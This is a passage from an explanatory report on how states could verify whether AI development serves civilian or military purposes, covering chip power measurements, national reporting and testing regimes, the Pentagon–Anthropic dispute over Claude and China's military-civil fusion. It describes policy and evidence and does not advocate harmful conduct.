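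Measurements closer to the chip are much more precise. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip. They recorded the chip's current 930 times, for five seconds each, while it trained or ran 17 language models or did other work, such as non-AI calculations. Their software sorted the recordings into training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models new to it.

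Training left a recognisable trace because each training step ends with an update to the weights. The chip briefly draws less current during this update, probably because memory speed limits how fast the update can run. A chip that is only running a model never makes this update. The sensor belongs to the inspector, so the operator can't simply fake its readings, as they could with the chip's own monitoring software.

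Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, and an inspector would need physical access to every chip fitted with a sensor. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested the same type of chip and detected undeclared training by comparing the current with earlier recordings of declared work. The recordings must contain only declared work, because an operator who secretly trained a model while the inspector was making them could hide similar training later.

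Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that checks based on a data centre's total power use would fail if the building also housed other power-hungry computing. They suggest building data centres solely for AI and away from sensitive military facilities, where inspectors might learn secrets unrelated to AI. They think states could do both within one or two years. A separate civilian site would be easier to inspect, although its location wouldn't prove that its customers were civilians.

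### Why the purpose of computing is hardest to verify

Even if sensors show beyond doubt that a chip is fine-tuning a model, the power measurements give an inspector no obvious way to tell whether the training examples are hospital X-rays or satellite pictures of missile launchers. This is because in both cases the chip compares the model's answers with the correct ones and adjusts the weights.

Aarne and Petrie come to a similar conclusion about chips with built-in devices that could check or restrict their use. They consider a chip that locks itself when used to operate a military drone. But it would be hard to detect from inside the chip that it was controlling a drone, and harder to tell whether the drone was dropping parcels or bombs. Even if the chip did block military use, an army might replace it with an unrestricted one when war began.

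Much of the verification literature does not address this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for instance, proposes recording a data centre's traffic so that inspectors can later check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. The paper explicitly does not cover which work the rules should allow or whether the declared work complies.

Baker and colleagues suggest that states could limit advanced models specialised for military purposes by restricting training data, for example by banning training with weapons data. An inspector would then use the chips to establish what training took place and the data to judge what the training was for. But Baker and colleagues concede that small models may be good enough for narrow military tasks, and such models could fall below the scale that their methods cover.

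Harack and colleagues estimate that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they rate verification as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same five years. Secrecy accounts for much of the difficulty with weapons, since few armies would let a rival examine the computer inside a missile. These estimates are expert judgements, and no international system of this kind has tested them.

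### Older chips as a sign of military use

Hickey suggests that the type of chip might indicate whether hardware is meant for military or civilian use. In 2024 Hickey expected armed forces to run foundation models mostly on chips made with older, "mature" manufacturing processes. Equipment in the field has to be durable, secure and reliable, and these qualities often matter more than speed. If Hickey is right, a data centre full of the newest chips is more likely to be civilian.

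Hickey based this expectation on the requirements of military equipment and on the older, smaller AI models that armed forces were using, not on a count of the chips they were buying for foundation models. It is a forecast, and it may apply better to drones than to headquarters. Hickey acknowledges that intelligence analysis and military research could use ordinary commercial chips. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies to build military applications with advanced models. If an officer uses such a model over a network, it may run on the same new chips that serve the company's civilian customers.

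FitzGerald and colleagues, on the other hand, designed their military model for devices with no network connection, where size and power limit the choice of chip. An army could easily use both kinds of system, so a chip's age is weak evidence of whether its use is military or civilian.

### Customers, funding and staff

Hickey observes that whether a system is civilian or military depends on who uses it. Contracts and invoices often name the user, or at least whoever is paying, but measuring a chip's current cannot identify either. An observer may therefore learn more about a computing project's purpose from these records than from its engineers.

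Data-centre records are most useful when they identify the tenants. Many AI developers rent chips from cloud companies, as OpenAI has done from Microsoft, so the owner of a building may have little to do with the work inside it. A cloud company could report how much chip time each tenant used, and an inspector could check whether the total matched the data centre's capacity.

Small gaps in such accounts could still matter. For example, 10,000 chips provide 240,000 chip-hours a day. If named civilian tenants account for 98% of that time, the remaining 4,800 chip-hours are enough for about 29 training runs the size of Park and colleagues'. Repairs and idle time might explain most of the gap, but the inspector would struggle to prove it.

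A customer's name can also mislead. A defence ministry might use a model to process pensions, while an apparently civilian reseller might pass it on to an air force. Defence contracts distinguish companies less well now that more leading AI companies take them. They show that a company does some military work, but not which of its models or chips that work involves.

Funding can link a particular project to an army more directly. Hanwha's support for the South Korean model did so because it was for that model, not just for the university departments that worked on it. A general investment in a lab by a fund that also owns arms companies would be much weaker evidence.

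Staff may know what a project is for, and their expertise can also be a clue. Hiring specialists in missile guidance suggests a military purpose, whereas hiring many machine-learning engineers suggests only that a lab is building large models. Baker and colleagues recommend interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, partly because these need no new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the forbidden work and how loyal they are. A secret fine-tuning project might involve only a handful of trusted people, so Baker and colleagues don't expect the methods to be reliable for small-scale work.

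An observer should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the observer starts with a 20% probability that a project is military, or odds of 0.25. Funding from an arms company has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the probability to 60%. Hiring missile specialists has a ratio of 5 on its own, and multiplying by both ratios would raise the probability to about 88%. But if the arms company's contract required the lab to hire those specialists, the hiring adds little to the evidence from the funding, and the probability should stay close to 60%.

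Business records are also unverified claims until someone checks them, and a government can pay for a secret programme through a front company. Even so, they usually reveal more about purpose than architectures, weights or chip measurements do. Among the technical inputs, only specialised fine-tuning data, scoring rules and the software that connects a model to other systems seem likely to reveal as much. The table compares what an observer could learn from each kind of evidence.

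| Input or record | What a lab or state could share | What it shows about purpose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Sources and general contents | Very little | Anything the model learns later |
| Fine-tuning data | Datasets, labels and sample records | A good deal, if the data are specialised | Whether the list is complete |
| Architecture and training recipe | Model design and training code | Almost nothing | What the model learned, and for whom |
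| Reward specification | Scoring rules and example tasks | A good deal, if the rules mention military aims | The purpose behind general aims such as speed |
| Surrounding software | Connecting code and a list of connected systems | A good deal, if it controls weapons | Software that a customer adds later |
| Weights | A copy of the model, or supervised tests of it | Abilities, with only hints of purpose | Hidden copies and later fine-tuning |
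| Chip ownership and location | A register of chips and data centres | Little, unless the site is military | Hidden chips and the identity of tenants |
| Chip use | Power measurements and usage records | Whether chips are training or running models, but not why | The user's aim, and small undeclared jobs |
| Customers and tenants | Contracts and accounts of chip time | Often the most direct evidence | Resellers, and what the customer does with the model |
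| Funding and staff | Funders, job roles and interviews | A good deal, if tied to one project | Front companies and small secret teams |

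## What labs tell their own governments and one another

Labs' reports to their governments rarely include customer records, specialised fine-tuning data or scoring rules, which are among the best evidence of a lab's purpose. Governments set up most of the existing channels to learn whether a model is dangerous, for example whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. This doesn't show whether the model is civilian or military, because a civilian model may have such abilities and a military model that orders spare parts may lack them.

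A US executive order of 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a large general model that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) notes that "dual-use" doesn't always refer to civilian and military uses, and sometimes means that a technology can do good or harm. (This is Joe O'Brien, not the O'Brien of *Deep Ignorance*.) A company could therefore report fully on a "dual-use" model without mentioning any military use.

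### The American reporting duty

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models before release, protect unreleased weights, publish what their models could and couldn't do, and share information about risks with governments and one another. No agency was responsible for checking compliance, and the commitments didn't cover military customers.

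Three months later President Joe Biden made some of this compulsory. In Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), he directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop dual-use foundation models. The companies had to describe their training activities and the security around them, who owned and held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

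The duty applied to a general model if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to a model trained mainly on biological sequences if its training took more than 10²³. It also applied to a cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which would take about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a top speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second.

At that speed, the 166 chip-hours that Park and colleagues spent on their South Korean defence model come to

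166 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 6 × 10²⁰ operations,

or about one 170,000th of the threshold. Even 2,000 such chips running flat out for two months would reach only a tenth of it. Biden's officials wanted to hear about models powerful enough to be dangerous in new ways, and the amount of computing is a reasonable guide to that, though not to military purpose.

One provision came closer to addressing purpose by requiring Commerce to propose rules for American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The reports would identify the customer, and foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to supply the same information about their own clients. But these reports would have given the American government information about foreigners, while a foreign government worried about American military AI needs information about American developers.

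Commerce began with a compulsory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system, in a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) that shows how such reporting would work in practice:

1. Every quarter, a company tells Commerce about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it plans for the next six months.
2. Commerce sends the company detailed questions, which it has to answer within 30 days.
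3. If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to send a fuller version. It has seven days to answer any requests for clarification.
4. A company with nothing new to report confirms this each quarter, and can stop after seven quarters in a row.

Commerce thought that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds. Its officials could send back an incomplete report, but the draft rule included no routine for checking whether a complete one was accurate. However, the Defense Production Act, the law behind the rule, lets the government inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony.

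Military purpose wasn't on the list of topics the questions had to cover. Commerce could have added it without much trouble, since the list was open-ended and already included "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security".

A foreign reader might have worried more about the reasons for the rule than about its gaps. Commerce argued that the American defence industry would have to build these commercial models into its products to stay competitive, and gave military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software as examples. It wanted the reports partly to learn which models were reliable and secure enough for this, and whether it should support the development of particular types. A rival government that obtained the reports could have read them as a list of potential military suppliers.

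President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The main federal channels since then have been voluntary.

### Government tests of models

The US government now relies mostly on testing models itself. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Companies often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the models could do without them. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement. OpenAI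 and Anthropic made similar agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

This verifies only a model's abilities. NIST's announcement describes access to models and doesn't mention training data, scoring rules or customers. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March the centre began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. This may eventually allow the centre to look at more sensitive material.

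The results also reach parts of the government outside the civilian office. Evaluators from across the government can take part, and a task force on AI and national security gives regular feedback. One of the aims NIST lists is a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition", which is unlikely to reassure a competitor.

In June 2026 Trump added a second voluntary arrangement, for models with advanced hacking abilities. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed several departments to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order bars the use of these provisions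 to create a compulsory licence.

The NSA is part of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, so a military intelligence agency decides which commercial models get this treatment. That may well be sensible for cyber defence, since the NSA has the expertise, but it would be a strange basis for assuring another country that the models are civilian. Other countries also can't read the terms of the framework, which the White House finalised in August but had not published by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

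Control of the testing centre has since moved closer to the president. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump told the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described a request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The halt in publishing may matter most to foreign governments, since published research was the part of the centre's work that they could read.

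Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry, tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping with chemical and biological weapons. Labs give it access to the models voluntarily, often before release, and it has no legal power to demand a model or a description of the training data.

### The White House accord

In late September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, previously xAI) signed a one-page accord at the White House. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that they committed to "four layers of controls and audits", which include internal evaluations, an audit by an outside firm and a review by each company's board. The standards are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding".

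Under the terms quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, independent auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They would have no reason to object to a targeting system that found the right targets. The companies also promised to work to stop their tools from hacking other systems "in unintended ways", but deliberately building a cyberweapon wouldn't break that promise.

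An auditor who already has access to a lab's internal evaluations could also check its military work if someone assigned that task, but it isn't obvious who would. Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer is among its other leaders. Senator Mark Warner complained that nobody yet knew what authority Clayton's role would have or whether it would include reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

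### Laws that require documentation

Some laws require developers to disclose the inputs more directly. Cheverton (2025), in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, found that American state laws on AI were mostly about consumer protection and civil rights. However, since January 2026, a California law has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, including where they came from, whether any were synthetic, and how they further the system's "intended purpose".

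The Californian law exempts systems that a developer made for national security, military or defence purposes and offers only to a federal body. It also doesn't provide for inspection of the summaries that developers post on their own websites. A second Californian law requires the largest labs to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, but it deals with catastrophic risks, regardless of who the customer is.

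The European Union's AI Act requires much more. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must document the model's intended tasks, architecture and training process, the type and origin of its training data, and the computing power used. The EU's AI Office can ask to see this documentation, and the company must also publish a summary of the training content. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, demand further information and evaluate models. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty, but not from the public summary.

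The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European lab sells a general model to businesses and a contractor adapts it for an army, the lab has to document the general model, but the army's system is outside the Act. Even for civilian adaptations, the Commission's guidelines generally treat whoever adapts a model as the provider of a new one only if the work took more than a third of the original model's training compute, and fine-tuning usually takes far less.

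Cheverton argues that the boundary around such exemptions is "porous", because rules for general models affect the products that armed forces can buy. The paper is mainly concerned with costs to the armed forces, but the same overlap means that a European regulator may hold detailed documents about the model underneath a military system. The regulator has no record linking the two. The disclosure problem recurs here, because that link would be both the most useful entry in a register and the most sensitive. Cheverton warns against recording it, since a register of the models behind military tools could be a security risk if hostile actors got into it.

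China's rules have a similar gap. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. If officials inspect the service, the company must explain the source, size and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. On paper, this gives regulators good access to the inputs. But the measures don't apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company that supplies only the army would have nothing to file under them.

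### What labs tell one another

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A lab that discovers a way round a model's safeguards, for instance, can warn the others before somebody uses it on their models. The agreement is voluntary and does not cover routine information about datasets and customers, which competition law and trade secrecy would make hard to share anyway.

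Rival labs might judge each other's purposes quite well if they did see each other's inputs. Their engineers know what commercial training data look like and would probably notice a dataset that made no business sense. But those six companies are all American, so their findings would still have to reach a foreign government, and a Chinese official would have little reason to accept Google's opinion of Microsoft.

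### Comparing the channels

| Channel | Who reports | What it covers | Who receives it | Who checks | Military purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | Seven US companies at first | Risks, test results, security of weights | Governments, other companies, the public | Nobody | Not covered |
| Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | Developers and cluster owners above the thresholds | Training activity, weights, test results, large clusters | Commerce Department | Officials check completeness and can inspect | Not listed, but officials could ask |
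| US testing agreements | Five labs, voluntarily | The model itself | Commerce Department and other agencies | Government evaluators test abilities | Not in the announced terms |
| Order 14409 | Developers who volunteer | The model, especially its hacking ability | NSA and other agencies | Government evaluators test abilities | Not covered |
| White House accord | Six companies | Whether systems work as intended | Company boards and auditors | Outside auditors | Not in the reported terms |
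| California's laws | Generative AI developers and large labs | Dataset summaries, safety plans, incidents | The public and a state office | No routine inspection of dataset summaries | Federal military systems exempt from dataset summaries |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Data, design, compute, intended tasks | AI Office; the public gets a summary | The Commission can demand information and evaluate models | Purely military systems excluded |
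| UK AI Security Institute | Labs, voluntarily | The model itself | The institute | Its staff test abilities | Not a standard test |
| China's 2023 measures | Providers of certain public services | Algorithm; data and labelling on inspection | Chinese regulators | Officials can inspect | Non-public systems exempt |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats, worrying capabilities | Other members | No outside body | Not covered |

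If a contractor in any of these countries repeated Park and colleagues' work for its own army, it would probably not have to report the project through any of the channels in the table. The project is far too small for the American thresholds, and the military or non-public exemptions would cover it in California, Europe and China. The testing bodies examine models that labs choose to bring them, and a model that answers questions about doctrine has no obviously dangerous ability for anyone to flag.

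Current reporting therefore helps with safety much more than with telling civilian from military development. Still, officials who test models or read technical documentation learn enough to ask better questions later, and the EU and China already have legal powers to demand information about training data. The military exemptions will be harder to change, because legislators wrote them on purpose and few governments want a consumer regulator or the public examining their army's software.

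### A clearinghouse for information about purpose

O'Brien and Ee's group proposed a clearinghouse in June 2024, while Biden's reporting duty was still in force. They thought that labs had too many reasons not to report what they found, and that the government was poorly organised to act on the reports it did get. Their model is the way security researchers handle software flaws, where whoever finds a flaw first tells the people who can fix it. The proposal has four steps:

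1. A "finder", such as a lab or an independent researcher, obtains evidence that a model has a dangerous capability.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator inside the US government, either voluntarily or under a legal duty.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the noteworthy ones to "defenders", including working groups of government agencies, each with a lead agency.
4. The defenders analyse the problem and prepare a response before the capability becomes public knowledge.

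In one of their examples, a lab discovers before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and AI developers use that ability to protect critical infrastructure. In the other, an improved open-source biology tool makes pathogens easier to design, and the government tracks the progress and gradually develops countermeasures. Trump's June 2026 order set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" to find and patch software vulnerabilities, but it doesn't collect reports about what AI models can do or why anyone built them.

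The clearinghouse would need a different trigger to share information about purpose, because a military project starts with a decision, whereas a dangerous capability can turn up by surprise during testing. A lab would have to report when it agreed, for example, to fine-tune a model for an armed force or to connect one to a weapon. The report would need to describe the customer, the fine-tuning data and the scoring rules. O'Brien and colleagues already allow for some facts other than capabilities, such as a model's propensity to cause extreme harm, so adding purpose wouldn't depart entirely from their design.

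The information would also come from different people. Those who test a model may not know who is buying it, but contract managers and cloud companies often do. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that computing providers could keep records and verify compliance, and those records might include customers whom a lab had left out of its own reports.

The sorting in the third step would cause more trouble. A coordinator looking for danger can set aside routine reports, but a foreign government seeking reassurance would need them to see that every fine-tuning job in a given period had an ordinary customer and ordinary data. The coordinator would therefore have to keep all the reports and check that none were missing. Labs with no military work would have to report that too, much as companies under the 2024 draft rule would have confirmed each quarter that they had nothing new to declare.

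Someone would also have to define military work. O'Brien and colleagues warn that vague definitions could lead some companies to report too much and others too little, and many of the experts they interviewed found the existing definitions of dangerous capabilities too vague. "Military purpose" could easily be even vaguer. One lab might report a model that books dental appointments for soldiers, while another might leave out a model that plans ammunition deliveries because it doesn't operate weapons.

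The greatest difficulty is probably that a lab gains nothing by reporting a secret military project to a clearinghouse. Its contract may also forbid it to tell anyone outside the project. By contrast, a lab that discovers its model can help design a pathogen may welcome the government's help, and it can report the discovery without betraying a client.

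## When the government that receives the information is also a customer

A lab that reported its training data, scoring rules and customers to its own government would often be reporting them to a military customer. Officials could use these reports to choose suppliers for the armed forces. A foreign government might then see the reporting as part of a military programme, even if the reports were meant only to reassure other countries.

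### How reporting can look like military cooperation

The argument rests on four premises.

1. A lab's reports would help a defence ministry as well as an inspector. For example, a list of fine-tuning data suggests what a model is for, and also whether it would work well in a military system.
2. The government that receives the reports buys AI for its armed forces, often from the same labs.
3. A foreign government can't see who reads the reports or what they do with them.
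4. A government that can't tell whether a rival is arming tends to assume that it is.

If all four premises are true, more reporting could make a foreign government more suspicious. The first is hard to dispute, since the Commerce Department cited the defence industry's needs as one reason for collecting reports under the 2024 draft rule.

But the reports may add less to what the military knows than the argument implies. A military buying a model can demand information about it in the contract. A foreign government that knows about the contract probably assumes this already, so a separate report to a civilian office would give it little new to fear. The argument is stronger for labs with no military contracts, because reporting would give the government information it wasn't getting as a buyer.

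A government could also try to keep the two roles apart. It could send the reports to a civilian agency, forbid that agency by law to share them with the defence ministry, and publish the terms. A foreign government could read the law and the terms, but it couldn't easily tell whether officials obeyed them. Legislatures can also change such laws when they matter most. In 1942, the US Congress let war agencies use census returns that the law had previously kept confidential.

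Current American arrangements are a long way from this, since the NSA already helps to choose which commercial models the government examines.

### Defence contracts and policies on military use

Several leading labs used to restrict military use of their AI. OpenAI's usage policy had a general ban on military uses until January 2024. Meta opened Llama, its family of downloadable models, to US national security agencies in November 2024, and Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

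Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each signed deals with the Pentagon by 2025, according to the Chatham House think tank paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...* (Bego, 2026). That July, the Pentagon awarded several companies $200 million contracts for AI tools. In December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give its three million staff secure access to generative AI. The platform included models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, so a Pentagon clerk and a civilian customer could be using versions of the same model.

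Bego expects this closeness between labs and armed forces to increase distrust between countries. Bego describes the paper's conclusions as speculative, but this one seems plausible because a contract can show that an army uses a model without showing what for. The army might be using it to summarise pension rules or reports on possible targets. A lab's usage policy could narrow the possibilities by ruling out some uses, provided the government accepted the limits.

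### The dispute over Claude

The Pentagon did not accept the limits Anthropic set on its Claude models. According to the company's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and in September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

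Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion, reports that in January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

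Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. As Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, one law deals with the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, and in August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had misused it. The other deals with the risk that "any person" will do so, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under it by two votes to one. By 20 November the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it would agree to a rehearing.

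To a foreign government, the dispute makes a lab's usage policies look like weak evidence of what its AI is for. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in negotiation and lost the customer because it would not give up the last two. An observer who sees a contract for "any lawful use" still has to guess which lawful uses the buyer intends. But Anthropic is plainly not just an arm of the state, since it refused its own defence ministry, took it to court and won one of the two cases.

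The appeals court's reasoning also gives labs cause to be careful about what they report. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority relied partly on Anthropic's acknowledgement that it builds restrictions into Claude. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the government had evidence of Claude refusing to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and of Anthropic objecting that a possible operation would break its terms.

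Suppose a lab told its government that its scoring rules penalise a model for helping to choose targets. A foreign government would find that reassuring, but after this ruling the Pentagon could treat it as a reason to exclude the lab. A lab that wants defence contracts might therefore omit such rules from its reports or its training.

### Military-civil fusion in China

The US government has similar suspicions about Chinese labs, and official Chinese policy adds to those suspicions. Under President Xi Jinping's strategy of "military-civil fusion", technology and resources are supposed to flow between civilian companies and China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). China's 2017 national plan for AI lists this as one of its main tasks.

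Few cases of the PLA using commercial language models are well documented. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) list ChatBIT, a PLA command system that had reached the demonstration stage, and Defense Llama, from the American company Scale AI. Developers reportedly built both systems on Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms didn't allow the Chinese one. Because anyone could download Llama, Meta had no Chinese military customer to declare, and neither its customer list nor a record of government contracts would have revealed that ChatBIT used its model.

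There is even less evidence about Chinese labs themselves. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Oxford, found only limited public evidence linking the Chinese lab DeepSeek and other Chinese technology companies to the PLA. Kot also cites earlier research finding that most of the PLA's newer AI suppliers were small and medium-sized companies. An observer who watched only China's famous labs could therefore miss much of the military work.

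### Distinguishability as a property of a country

Kot's main argument is that distinguishability depends on countries as well as technologies. Taiwan has long dominated the manufacture of advanced chips, but this has troubled the United States much less than China's recent technological rise. That difference would be hard to explain if the chips alone determined how threatened a government felt.

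Kot identifies two features of a country that affect how other countries see its technology. State-business relations describe how far private companies have to serve the state's aims. An observer might judge this by who owns a company, whether the state can appoint its directors, and how much it depends on subsidies. Civil-military integration describes how far the civilian and defence industries share technology, factories and people. A high degree of either makes it easier for a government to turn civilian technology to military use, which makes foreign governments more suspicious of that technology.

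Kot tests this with process tracing, which follows one case through time and looks for evidence of how a suspected cause produced its effect. The case is US policy towards China. Kot treats the strictness of American export controls as a measure of how threatened the US government felt, and compares it with changes in the Chinese economy.

| Period | China's economy, in Kot's account | US export controls |
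|---|---|---|
| Mao Zedong | The state ran business, and defence needs came first | Total embargo until 1971 |
| Deng Xiaoping to Hu Jintao | Private business grew; defence firms turned to civilian markets, and later the army sought commercial technology | Mostly looser, apart from an arms embargo after 1989 |
| Xi Jinping | The party tightened its control, and policy promoted military-civil fusion | Increasingly strict, with country-wide limits on advanced chips from 2022 |

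When the US set export rules for computers in 1996, American officials thought they could tell Chinese civilian buyers from military ones. The rules let US companies sell computers without a licence to civilian buyers in China if the machines could perform no more than 7,000 million theoretical operations a second. The limit for military buyers was 2,000 million.

That confidence later declined. The Entity List names foreign organisations that face restrictions on buying American technology. Kot counted 132 Chinese entries for supporting military uses in May 2019 and 712 in March 2025. Listing organisations one at a time was also easy to evade, because a listed company could start again under another name. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China, including ordinary commercial products.

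The history only partly fits the theory. The United States relaxed the embargo in 1971, while Mao was still in power, because it wanted China's help against the Soviet Union. In the 1980s it also sold China some military equipment. Kot accepts that distinguishability hardly mattered in those years, since the United States was willing to strengthen China's army.

The 1990s are harder to explain. China was already trying to bring commercial technology into its armed forces, so under the theory controls should have tightened, but they loosened. Kot replies that Western observers overestimated how independent Chinese companies had become. That may be right, but the theory then depends on what American officials believed, and Kot says only that China's reforms "likely strengthened" their confidence. The growing rivalry between the United States and China could also have caused both the suspicion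 and the later controls.

Kot acknowledges that a single case can't establish a general rule, and that the thesis studies American perceptions, mostly through English-language sources. It doesn't test how China sees the United States, but a Chinese official who applied the same criteria to American labs would find many reasons for concern. Kot cites research suggesting that the United States has a larger and more mature system for combining public and private work on defence technology than China does. Kot also lists executives' military ties as a warning sign, and in June 2025 the US Army made executives from Meta and OpenAI reserve officers.

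If Kot is right, a foreign government would find the same report more reassuring from some countries than from others. In 2012 a US congressional committee asked the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei about its structure and its links with the Chinese government and army, and found the answers unclear and incomplete. Better answers might have helped, but an observer who believes that a state can order a company to do military work will worry even if the company isn't doing any.

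### Hickey's conversion ratio

Hickey's conversion ratio is one way to think about how much a lab's purpose matters. If an x% improvement in civilian AI leads to a y% improvement in military AI, the ratio is y/x.

Suppose civilian models improve by 20%. If military capability improves by 2% as a result, the ratio of military to civilian improvement is 2/20 = 0.1. If it improves by 18%, the ratio is 18/20 = 0.9. These percentages are invented, and there is no agreed way to measure either kind of improvement, so the ratio is more useful for reasoning than for calculation.

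The ratio measures how much of the benefit of civilian work also goes to the military, although Hickey treats a ratio close to 1 as a sign of low distinguishability. If a foreign government knew for certain that all of a rival lab's work was civilian, it could mostly relax if the ratio were 0.1. If the ratio were 0.9, the rival's army would still get most of the benefit, so knowing the lab's purpose would be little comfort. Sharing information about purpose is therefore most useful when the ratio is low.

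In July 2024 Hickey judged that military involvement with AI models was low. Models weren't reliable enough for many military settings, and armed forces would have had to test them and retrain staff before using them. The leading labs also earned their money from civilian customers. By contrast, Fairchild Semiconductor, an early American chipmaker, at one time got up to 95% of its revenue from the military or the space agency NASA, so it had more reason to design for military needs.

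Part of that judgement now looks out of date. Hickey described the military use of foundation models as "very limited", which hardly fits a platform intended for three million people. Many of those people may use the models for routine paperwork, so wide access doesn't necessarily mean a large military gain. But once an army has approved a platform and trained its staff, it can replace an old commercial model with a better one fairly cheaply. The next civilian improvement should then reach the army sooner, which raises the ratio even if the gains so far have been small.

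The ratio probably also varies a lot between tasks. It may be high for translating documents or writing software, which are much the same job in a civilian office and a military headquarters. Hickey expects more difference in drones, which need to navigate physical space, can't wait for a distant data centre to respond, and have little room for powerful chips.

### Separate models, staff and facilities

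A lab or a government could try to lower the ratio, and make reports more believable, by separating military work from civilian work.

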